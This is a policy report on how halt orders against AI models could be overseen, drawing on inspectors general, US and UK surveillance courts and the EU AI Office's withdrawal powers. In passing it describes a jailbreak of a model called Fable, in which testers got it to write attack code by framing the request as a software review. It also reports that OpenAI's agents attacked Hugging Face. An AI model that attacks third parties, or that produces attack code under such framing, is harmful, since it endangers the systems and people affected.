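Congress created a special inspector general in October 2008 to oversee the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the government's $700 billion bank rescue fund. Twenty-seven members of Congress asked the first inspector general, former prosecutor Neil Barofsky, to examine payments to the trading partners of AIG, an insurer that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had saved from bankruptcy with an $85 billion loan.

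AIG had sold banks credit default swaps, which worked like insurance on mortgage-related securities. As the securities lost value, AIG had to give the banks cash as collateral. In November 2008 the New York Fed arranged to end many of these contracts. If a bank held a security with a face value of $100 that was now worth $48, and AIG had already handed over $52, a company financed mainly by the New York Fed bought the security for $48 and let the bank keep the $52, for a total of $100. In all, the banks received about $27.1 billion for their securities and kept $35 billion in collateral.

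Barofsky's audit, published in November 2009, examined why the trading partners had lost nothing. New York Fed staff had telephoned eight of the largest over two days to ask them to accept less. Only UBS was willing, and it offered to give up 2% if the others did the same. A 2% cut to the whole sum would have saved about $1.2 billion. The staff recommended paying in full, and they told Barofsky that the New York Fed's president, Timothy Geithner, "acquiesced".

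Officials said they wanted to treat every bank alike and respect the contracts. They also thought it wrong to use their power as the banks' regulator when they were acting for AIG, or to threaten a bankruptcy they did not intend. Neil Barofsky told Congress that these concerns were valid but had left the negotiations with little chance of success (*Statement of Neil Barofsky*, 2010). Equal treatment, for example, let any major bank block concessions by the others.

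The New York Fed had also said that the French regulator refused to let two French banks accept a loss. After the audit came out, the regulator told Barofsky's office that it had been open to further talks. It would not say exactly what it had told the Fed at the time, so Barofsky could cast doubt on the Fed's account but not disprove it.

The Federal Reserve rejected the criticism on the day of the audit, according to Central Banking's *Fed counters criticisms of AIG rescue*. In January 2010, a Treasury spokesperson said that the loan behind the payments was on track for full repayment. Barofsky called this misleading because the Treasury expected to lose more than $30 billion on its other support for AIG.

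The Treasury was right about the loan, but its forecast for the rest was too pessimistic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2013), the Federal Reserve's loans were repaid with $35.6 billion in income and gains, while TARP lost $12.5 billion on AIG, leaving the government with a net gain of about $23 billion. This gain doesn't settle whether the banks should have accepted less.

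The audit came a year after the payments and recovered no money, but it let Barofsky check one of the government's arguments for secrecy. The Federal Reserve had refused to name the banks, warning that disclosure could destabilise AIG and the markets. AIG eventually named them under pressure from Congress and the public, and Barofsky found no sign of the predicted harm.

However, a House committee later obtained documents that his auditors had never received, and he opened an investigation into how fully the Federal Reserve had cooperated. An inspector with a right to every relevant file may still not know which ones to ask for.

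### A dedicated inspector or the department's own?

A department's inspector general normally examines only that department, but Congress can let a special inspector general examine a programme across several. Such an inspector would have been useful in June 2026, when Amazon's chief executive spoke to the White House and the treasury secretary before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic. Commerce's inspector general could have reconstructed Commerce's part in the decision but would have had no authority over the Treasury or the White House, which has no inspector general of its own.

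Special inspectors general have usually been temporary. The Congressional Research Service found none operating in 2026, because the offices for the bank rescue, Afghanistan and pandemic lending had all closed. A department's inspector general has a permanent office and time to learn how the department works, but overseeing an AI agency might be a small part of the job.

Congress could create a permanent inspector general for AI enforcement with authority over every agency involved, similar to the one it created for the intelligence agencies. But this inspector general would be as easy to remove as the others.

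### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the inspectors general received a two-sentence email dismissing them because of "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings. Trump called the dismissals "a very standard thing to do".

Presidents of both parties have removed inspectors, though not on this scale. In 2020 Trump removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors within two months. The Congressional Research Service noted that this had drawn attention in Congress to how independent inspectors were. Congress responded in 2022 by strengthening the notice rule. The president must now tell Congress 30 days before removing an inspector and give a "substantive rationale". Joe Biden removed one inspector under this rule in 2024. Trump gave no advance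 notice of his removals in 2025.

Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later. She wrote that missing those 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She postponed deciding on other remedies, which could include back pay, until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case. The lawsuit was still listed as open in July 2026.

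Thirty days' notice can matter a lot in an emergency. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted only eighteen days, so an inspector who received notice on the first day could have questioned officials and written to Congress before leaving. Reyes treated the lost month as an injury to the inspectors, but Congress also lost a month in which to ask them what they were investigating.

America First Legal, a conservative group, supported the president in a brief filed on behalf of a former Transportation Department inspector. The group argued that presidents can dismiss the officials they appoint unless a narrow exception applies, and that reinstating the inspectors would make executive officials less accountable. The concern about accountability is reasonable, since inspectors can subpoena companies and some of their staff can make arrests. But the notice rule let the president remove any inspector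 after a month.

The White House also removed three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that January. The board reviews counterterrorism programmes, including secret surveillance, and its members can see classified material. The removals left one member, too few to open new investigations. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for two of the three, although the board's statute does not expressly limit removals. An appeals court suspended his ruling in July.

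### Trump v. Slaughter

The case that Reyes was waiting for concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed the president to remove commissioners only for causes such as neglect of duty, but Trump had dismissed her without one. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld this kind of protection.

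Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss officials who use it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution never mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She predicted chaos as courts worked out which other officials had lost their protection from removal.

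According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Supreme Court majority said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties". An AI enforcement agency plainly does this when it issues a halt order, so Congress probably cannot protect the agency's heads from dismissal. The National Transportation Safety Board's similar protection now looks vulnerable.

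The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, could stay in her job while her case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

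The decision did not directly change the rules for inspectors general, because the 1978 act already lets the president dismiss them without cause. But it made Congress's power to give them stronger protection less certain. Earlier cases allowed removal limits for "inferior officers", who work under a superior other than the president, if they had limited duties and made no policy. An inspector who only investigates and recommends might qualify. Protecting one who could also cancel a halt order would be much harder, so Congress may have to choose between giving inspectors such powers and protecting them from removal.

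Congress can still control how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or more than a simple majority of votes. If a five-member commission can have only three members from one party, requiring four votes gives the other party a say. A president who dismissed the opposing members would then leave the commission unable to issue orders, which would prevent needed halts as well as wrongful ones. If a body only oversees others, a quorum requirement helps a president who wants less oversight, because dismissing enough members stops the body from acting, as happened with the privacy board.

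Courts are now considering whether the president can also dismiss career staff despite civil service law. In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to hear a challenge to such dismissals, according to *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (Wagner, 2026). Judge Jesse Furman ruled against the administration in a New York case in October, according to *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (Wagner, 2026). In early December another judge let a dismissed immigration judge pursue a similar claim, according to *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (Wagner, 2026). These cases affect inspectors general because career auditors and investigators do most of their work. If the administration wins, it could keep an inspector general in office but dismiss the staff who wrote an unwelcome report.

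### Who holds the posts now

The inspector general's post at Commerce was apparently empty in September 2026. Duane Townsend was still using the title of acting inspector general in December 2025, after the legal time limit had passed. The limit is usually 210 days, or 300 after a change of president. The GAO reported the violation in *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* (2026) and said nobody was using the acting title any more.

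The office kept working, and in October it published *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Department of Commerce* (Commerce OIG, 2026), an annual report required by law. But an office without a confirmed head may be slower to challenge the secretary over something like the Megaspeed investigation. At Homeland Security, Joseph Cuffari, whom Trump appointed in 2019, kept his job through the January 2025 dismissals.

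Some nominees for other vacancies have close ties to the administration. Trump's nominee for the Education Department had defended the mass dismissals, according to *Trump’s new Education IG nominee continues dizzying run of leadership changes* (Newhouse, 2026). The nominee for the Interior Department was reportedly already working in the inspector's office as a political appointee, according to *Project 2025 contributor nominated for government watchdog position* (Newhouse, 2026). Both facts make it harder for outsiders to trust a report that clears a department, though neither proves that the nominee would go easy on one.

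The government can also weaken inspectors without dismissing them. In autumn 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors' shared council for more than a month. This took several inspectors' websites offline, along with some of the pages where people report wrongdoing. The Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis showing that some inspectors published far fewer reports than usual in the six months to March 2026, after staff cuts across the government.

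### Overseers the president cannot easily dismiss

The comptroller general, who runs the Government Accountability Office for Congress, serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. The position is much better protected than an inspector general's, but the president still makes the nomination. In November 2026 Trump chose Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, according to *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026).

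A bipartisan group in Congress is supposed to recommend candidates to lead the Government Accountability Office (GAO) before the president nominates one. *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (Heckman, 2026) cites a Senate committee aide who said the nomination of Ueland, Trump's pick, had bypassed that process. The committee approved Ueland on 1 December. Republican Senator Thom Tillis kept him out of a group vote on several nominees, according to *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026), so the Senate would have to vote on him separately. If it confirms him, his 15-year term will protect him from later presidents as well.

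The office is also slow. It published its review of the AIG rescue in 2011, almost two years after Barofsky's audit. It cannot cancel an order, and Congress could not simply give it that power, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The same rule would limit any other inspector who answered to Congress.

The Constitution lets Congress authorize courts to appoint inferior officers. A panel of judges once chose the independent counsels who investigated senior officials, and in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld that system, including its rule that the attorney general could remove a counsel only for good cause. A court-appointed inspector would not owe the job to the president, but *Slaughter* left open whether the president could dismiss such an inspector.

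Whistleblowers can act sooner than any of these, because they may already know what happened. An engineer at the agency could report that test results did not support a halt order, or that managers had ignored results that justified one. Intelligence employees can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who sends it to the agency head to pass on to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent.

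Federal employees facing retaliation usually turn to the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board, but Trump dismissed the special counsel and a Democratic member of the board in February 2025. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed new officials to several oversight and workforce bodies, some of which the administration had cut back or weakened, according to *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate* (Newhouse, 2026). An engineer deciding whether to report a bad order would have to rely on these bodies for protection.

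### Staff who could judge a halt order

Accountants and lawyers could establish who called whom before the June order, but not whether Fable was dangerous. To determine that, an inspector would need a few security engineers who could repeat Amazon's jailbreak and judge how much the resulting code would help an attacker. People experienced in testing AI models would have to run the same requests on competing models, since a flaw that all the models share does not justify halting only one. If the order cut off compute, the team would also need someone who knows how data centres operate and which other customers would lose service.

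The 1978 act lets inspectors ask other agencies for help, and the obvious one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own testing body. But Commerce cited the center's work when it defended the June order, so the center's staff would be checking their own results. Borrowing engineers from a competing developer would create a different conflict of interest. The inspector would probably have to employ a small permanent team with security clearances and its own computing budget.

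The team would also need the model as it was on the day of the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier before Fable came back online, so a test of the restored model would show little about whether the original safeguards had failed. A halt law could require the developer to keep a sealed copy of the model and its safeguards, and the agency to keep its test results, until the inspector finished.

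## Oversight in secret: surveillance courts in the United States and Britain

An inspector general can read classified evidence about a halt order, but usually only after the emergency is over. A judge who might lift the order needs that evidence within days, and the company needs some way to answer it. American judges have ruled on secret surveillance requests since 1978, and a 2016 law requires British judges to approve the most intrusive ones. Their experience shows how much a judge can check when hearing only from the government.

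### Secrets an AI emergency might involve

Suppose an agency halts a model because the model has found a flaw in software that hospitals use. Anyone who learns the details can attack hospitals that haven't installed a fix, so the details should stay secret until most users have installed it. That usually takes weeks or months. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give a software maker 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw.

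Secrecy about a dangerous capability may have to last longer. If testers find questions that get a model to give real help with a biological weapon, those questions stay dangerous for as long as people can use that model or a similar one. The agency can still say publicly that the model gives such help. An informant in a foreign laboratory may need protection for life, but a developer can usually answer an allegation without knowing who made it.

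Trade secrets are a weak reason to keep evidence from a developer, since most of the secrets in the file will be its own. If the agency has also tested competitors' models, a court can restrict those results to the developer's outside lawyers and experts, as US courts often do with confidential material in patent cases.

None of this justifies hiding an order's legal basis or how to appeal it. Yet the White House has not published its AI review framework, so the public cannot see even the procedural rules.

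### A court that hears only the government

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the FBI may wiretap or search people it suspects of working for a foreign power. The government must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the suspicion is true. The hearing is *ex parte*, meaning that only the government takes part, because a target who knew about it would stop using the phone. Judges also approve ordinary criminal wiretaps *ex parte*, but defendants can often challenge those later. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, told the Senate that this court's orders had not faced that later challenge (Horowitz 2019, *DOJ OIG FISA Report*).

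The chief justice picks the court's 11 judges from the federal trial courts, according to *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. They serve up to seven years and cannot be chosen again. They hold their ordinary judgeships for life, so the president can't dismiss them for refusing a request. But the chief justice alone chooses them, and nobody has to confirm the choice.

In an emergency the attorney general can start the surveillance without waiting for the court, but must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days, according to the statutory text on CustomsMobile. If no judge approves it by then, the surveillance has to stop. An AI law could copy this default, so that a halt order lapsed after a week unless the agency persuaded a judge to extend it. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act does the opposite and lets the government win if the judge does not rule in time.

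The court can also appoint outsiders with security clearances as *amici curiae* (friends of the court) to argue for privacy or explain technology. It normally must when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The judges may take suggestions for whom to appoint from members of the privacy board, which the January 2025 dismissals left with one member. The court decides which questions an outsider may address, and the government can withhold privileged material. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported seven such appointments and 352 applications in 2024, so most applications involve no outsider.

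### What the approval rate can't show

The Justice Department (2026) reported that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and changed only eight of them. These figures understate the judges' influence, because the government must submit a draft at least a week before it wants a ruling, and it often rewrites or drops the draft after hearing the judges' concerns. The courts' own figures include the outcomes of these drafts.

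| Applications for surveillance or physical searches | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

By this count, the judges changed or refused about 26% of requests in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Some changes were modest, such as a new reporting requirement or a shorter surveillance period. The increase could mean the judges became stricter or the drafts got worse.

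Suppose four of every hundred draft surveillance applications are unjustified. A perfect court would approve 96 and a court that signed everything would approve 100, a small difference for outsiders to detect. If the perfect court warned the government about the four bad drafts and the government withdrew them, that court would also approve every final application.

Comparisons over time are also difficult. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court rejected 21 applications in the roughly 40 years before President Trump first took office, and that in 2017 it rejected 26 in full and 50 in part. Some of that increase probably comes from a 2015 law that required the courts to publish their own figures, which include abandoned drafts.

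None of these numbers shows whether the facts in the applications were true. To find that out, someone has to compare the applications with the FBI's files.

### The Carter Page applications

Horowitz's office made that comparison for Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russia. In August 2016 FBI lawyers considered the evidence for surveillance a "close call". The next month investigators received reports about Page from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and these persuaded the FBI to apply. A Justice Department lawyer had warned that someone linked to a rival campaign might have hired Steele.

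The court approved the first application and three renewals. Horowitz found seven significant errors or omissions in the first application, and 17 in total by the last renewal. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI information that cast serious doubt on his reports, but investigators did not tell the department's lawyers, and none of the renewals mentioned it. All four applications also left out that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency from 2008 to 2013. He had told that agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, including a contact that overlapped with the FBI's case against him.

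Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents had misled the court on purpose, but they gave him no satisfactory explanation. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page's relationship with the other agency. Horowitz did not speculate about whether the court would have rejected accurate applications. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications submitted had not established probable cause.

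The FBI already had a system for preventing factual errors, the Woods Procedures, which it had adopted in 2001 after the court complained about mistakes in 75 applications. An agent must keep a file with a document supporting every fact in the application, and a supervisor must check it.

To see whether the Page case was unusual, Horowitz's auditors selected 29 applications, not at random, from more than 700 at eight FBI offices. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI could not produce the files for four of them. The other 25 all had problems, about 20 each on average and about 65 in the worst. The auditors had not yet judged how serious the problems were.

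Many of the errors turned out to be trivial. In August 2020, *Justice Department Completes Review of Errors in FISA Applications* (Gordon, 2020) reported that the department's own review had found 202 minor errors and two material ones, meaning errors relevant to probable cause. Typing mistakes and mismatched dates accounted for 77 of the minor errors. In one material error, the FBI had written that a target sympathised with a particular terrorist group, when a witness had mentioned only "radical Muslim causes". The department thought neither material error invalidated an order.

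DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives a slightly worse final count of 209 errors, four of them material. It also found that files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications.

The Page case was therefore probably much worse than average, but the weakness it exposed was general. The Woods Procedures check whether documents support what an application includes, so they can't reveal omissions, which were the most damaging failures in the Page case. A careful judge can question every line of an application without guessing that a contrary document exists. If the court had heard from Page, he could easily have told it about his work with the other agency.

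An AI agency could make the same mistake by telling a judge about a jailbreak without mentioning that other companies' models gave the same help. Anthropic raised that objection on the night it received the June order.

### Reforms since 2019

The U.S. Congress tightened the procedure in the *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024). Officials must now swear to their facts and certify that the government's lawyers know of anything that might cast doubt on the application. The judge who granted an order against an American normally has to hear any request to extend it. The court must also assign a lawyer to analyze in writing the weaknesses of each application that targets an American. Anyone in government who deliberately misleads the court faces at least suspension without pay.

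The assigned lawyer comes closest to being an opponent. But the law requires this lawyer to review the application and doesn't mention the FBI's underlying files, so the lawyer could miss an omission for the same reason the judge would. The certification depends on agents recognising which facts hurt their case, something the Page investigators had repeatedly failed to do.

The best later figures cover a different problem, how FBI staff search data collected under Section 702. Section 702 lets the government obtain foreigners' communications from US companies, including messages to and from Americans. DOJ OIG (2025) found that improper searches, which had been rising since around 2016, fell after a series of reforms. According to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025), the Justice Department judged that 98.6% of searches for Americans' information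 followed the rules. So training and audits can change how the FBI behaves, but the figures don't show whether its applications to the court have become more accurate.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Anyone drafting an expiry date for halt powers would need to specify whether existing orders expire when the law does.

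### Britain's two approvals

In Britain a minister must decide that an interception warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. The commissioners are serving or retired senior judges. Parliament must normally agree before anyone can remove one, so they are much better protected than a US inspector general. If a commissioner refuses a warrant, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to reconsider.

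A minister can issue an urgent warrant immediately, but a commissioner must rule on it by the end of the third working day afterwards, which is Wednesday if the minister signs on a Friday. If the commissioner refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the commissioner can order officials to destroy what they collected. Urgency can also lead to procedural mistakes. The *Report published on oversight and use of investigatory powers* from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) mentions an error in how the Home Office signed out-of-hours warrants in 2021. IPCO found the error and was later satisfied that the Home Office had dealt with it.

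The commissioners refused few applications for the more intrusive powers in 2023. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner's 2023 Annual Report* presents this as a sign of careful preparation and rigorous review. That may be right, but a low refusal rate is as ambiguous in Britain as in America. The judge also reads the same application as the minister, so the judge's independent opinion rests on the same facts.

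IPCO's inspectors make up for some of this. They carried out 386 inspections in 2023, and the office oversees more than 600 public authorities, according to Starmer (2025). An inspector who visits an authority can look for documents that the application left out. But the public learns the results slowly. The commissioner sent the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2024* (2025) to the prime minister in July 2025, and Parliament received it that December.

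Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can also complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, free of charge and without proof that it happened. The tribunal can examine secret evidence, cancel warrants and award compensation. A complainant who loses usually hears only that the tribunal has not ruled in their favour, which could mean that the surveillance was lawful or that there wasn't any.

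Even these judges can be misled. MI5, the domestic security service, gave the tribunal and the High Court false evidence in a case about an informant known as Agent X. It claimed that it had never confirmed to the BBC that he was an informant, but a BBC reporter could prove that an officer had. As with Page, the judges lacked a fact that someone outside the government knew, but this time that person was in a position to tell them. In September 2025 the prime minister directed the commissioner to investigate, as IPCO announced.

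### Ways to answer secret evidence

When a court hears evidence that one side may not see, Britain often uses a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded person's interests in the closed part of the hearing. After reading the secret evidence, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. This would be a serious handicap in a dispute about an AI model, because the advocate might read that the model had helped with an attack but be unable to ask the developer's engineers whether the test behind that claim made sense.

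Cleared counsel are the company's own lawyers, whom the government allows to see the secret material on condition that they don't pass it on. They know the client's product better than an outsider would, and the government could clear a few of the company's engineers as well. But the government decides who gets a clearance. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at the law firm Perkins Coie, which had worked for his opponents, though a trial judge ruled against the order in May. A start-up would probably have no cleared staff when the agency's order arrived. Congress could have judges keep a list of cleared lawyers and engineers, as the surveillance court does with its outside advisers.

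A summary lets the company itself respond. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocate. US criminal courts can replace a classified document with a summary if the defendant can still mount substantially the same defence. For the June order, a one-sentence summary could have said, without naming the vulnerable software, that testers got Fable to write attack code by asking it to review and repair software. Anthropic could then have responded with tests of other models.

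Delayed release comes too late to help the company while its model is offline, but it lets outsiders check the government's claims afterwards. The surveillance court's approval of the Section 702 programme on 18 March 2025 became public on 12 September, according to ODNI, the office of the US intelligence director. The 2024 law gives officials 180 days to finish a declassification review once they begin it. Officials can also quickly change their minds about what must stay secret. The number of Section 702 certifications was blacked out in the courts' report for 2024, then restored in June 2025 because the government no longer considered it classified, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

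### A target that knows about the order

Surveillance courts hold one-sided hearings mainly because the target must not know about the warrant. That reason does not apply to a halt order, which the developer learns of as soon as it arrives because it has to obey. The agency therefore needs to justify secrecy only for particular pieces of evidence. The developer can attend the rest of the hearing, and it will often know more about the model than anyone else in the room.

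The public may still not know about an order. Users would notice if a popular model went offline, but not if a company had to stop a training run. The government might also forbid the company to mention the order, as it often does with national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records. The Justice Department reports that the FBI made about 29,200 such requests in 2025.

Companies can contest this kind of secrecy. In early 2025 Apple went to the British tribunal, reportedly over a secret government demand for access to encrypted data. The Home Office wanted to keep even the basic details of the case private, but the tribunal refused in April, so the public at least learned that Apple was challenging the government.

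## The European AI Office: an existing power to restrict or withdraw models

In 2024 the European Union passed the AI Act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, require a company to take a general-purpose model off the European market. Unlike the orders discussed so far, this power rests on a law written for AI models. The Commission acts through its AI Office and has been able to enforce the rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

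### The powers, before and after the 2026 amendments

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts |
| 93 | Request compliance or risk reduction, or request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

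According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a company that fails to comply with a "request" under Article 93, even though the word sounds voluntary.

The AI Office's testers can also get much more access to a model than American testers, who depend on what developers agree to show them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand the same access that the company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing.

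The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged. It also strengthened the AI Office's powers over finished products, such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the product and the model behind it. The office can inspect that company's premises, order it to withdraw the product, and charge daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

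For models, Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but sets no rate for them, so the main threat is a single fine. A company with an annual turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million. Daily penalties at the top rate would be about €4.1 million each and would take 219 days to reach the same sum.

### A withdrawal step by step

The Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. If a majority of them agree, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model on sale in Europe, for example because they believe it can attack hospital networks without human help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) gives the office two weeks to act on the alert or close it, starting once the office has all the information it asks for. The Commission can also act without an alert, for example after a complaint.

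The office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it takes any measure in response to an alert. It would probably then test the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission needs an evaluation showing "serious and substantiated concern" before it can request measures to reduce a risk. The article attaches no such condition to withdrawal, though withdrawal is harsher, and requires only that any request be "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality would presumably stop the Commission from withdrawing a model when a milder measure would work.

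The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic got out of its June order in a similar way, but the EU procedure ends in a formal decision instead of a minister's letter.

The company also has a right to a hearing, which the AI Act takes from the EU's product-safety rules (EUR-Lex, 2024). Officials must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. With two weeks to process an alert and two for the hearing, an ordinary withdrawal would take about a month, plus any time needed for testing.

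At the hearing, a company might have to argue against a withdrawal without seeing the test results behind it, because the Commission lets the company see its file only after sending it preliminary findings for a fine. The company could object that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone access to their own file.

The Commission, not the AI Office's technical staff, decides whether to restrict or withdraw a model. The 27 commissioners can decide together or delegate the decision, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, would normally sign it.

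If the company refuses to withdraw the model, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages. At this stage the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full documents, but its own employees cannot. The outside experts are therefore in much the same position as Britain's special advocates.

### Urgent orders and training runs

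The Act has no separate urgent procedure for general-purpose models, but the Commission has two ways to move faster. One is to skip the prior hearing, which the product-safety rules allow when a measure is too urgent to wait. The Commission must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure, though it is reviewing its own decision.

The July implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The regulation sets no expiry date for such an order and no deadline for opening a full case.

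A company could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislature never granted. The Act authorises it to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for cases that may lead to fines, but does not mention interim orders. By contrast, the EU's competition regulation and its Digital Services Act both expressly provide for interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that its own regulation only deals with timing. That reply is reasonable, but the question is open enough that a company would almost certainly raise it.

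The interim power depends on an apparent infringement, so it would not cover a dangerous model whose developer had followed every rule.

The Commission has no clear power to stop a training run. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Restriction, withdrawal and recall also concern a model's availability on the market. A developer could therefore probably keep training a model, or using an unreleased one in its own research, even if the AI Office considered it dangerous. It could also keep selling a withdrawn model outside Europe.

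### Review by the EU courts

EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* page sets out. The company that receives a decision has about two months to ask the General Court to annul it. Anyone else must normally show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which customers can rarely do. A European start-up that built its product on the withdrawn model probably could not bring the kind of case that Legion LegalTech filed in Washington.

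Suing does not suspend the decision. EU law presumes that the Commission's acts are valid until a court annuls them, since otherwise any company could postpone an order by filing a case. To get the decision suspended, the company must ask the court's president for interim relief and show that it has an arguable case and would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The president also weighs the company's interests against the public's.

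Financial losses usually don't count as irreparable, because the company might recover them later as damages. The main exception is a loss that threatens the company's survival. A start-up with one model would therefore have a better chance of interim relief than a large developer with many products.

Two recent technology cases give an idea of the timing. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sued in November 2023 over its designation under the Digital Markets Act. The General Court's president refused interim relief about twelve weeks later, and the court dismissed the case in July 2024 under a fast-track procedure. Amazon sued in July 2023 over its duties under the Digital Services Act. About twelve weeks later, it won a suspension of its duty to publish an archive of advertisements. The Court of Justice overturned that suspension after six months, and Amazon lost its main case in November 2025.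 The Banco Popular investors waited five years for their first judgment.

Twelve weeks is more than four times as long as the June controls on Anthropic's models lasted. In extreme cases the president can suspend a decision within days, before the Commission has replied. A developer whose only model was offline would surely ask for such a suspension.

The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they can only uphold or annul a withdrawal. On technical questions they usually look only for a manifest error, much as they did in the Banco Popular cases.

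### The Ombudsman, the auditors and Parliament

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration, including unreasonable delay. The Commission must hand over the documents the Ombudsman asks for, and its officials must testify. A US developer could probably complain through a European subsidiary. But the Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission, and the office cannot investigate facts already before a court.

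The European Court of Auditors can demand any document it needs for its audits of Commission spending. The Court could report that the AI Office had too few testers, but a dispute over whether a particular model was dangerous would mostly fall outside its job.

The Commission must answer questions from the European Parliament, which can also set up a committee of inquiry. Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign with a two-thirds majority, but this is far too drastic a response to one bad order. None of the three bodies can lift a withdrawal or force the Commission to order one.

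Members of Parliament can at least complain publicly about inaction. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, said the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Yicai report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### A regulator inside the Commission

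The Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, so it is not a separate agency and has no independent board or protected head. The Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry. Its *AI Act* page describes the law as addressing AI's risks and positioning Europe "to play a leading role globally".

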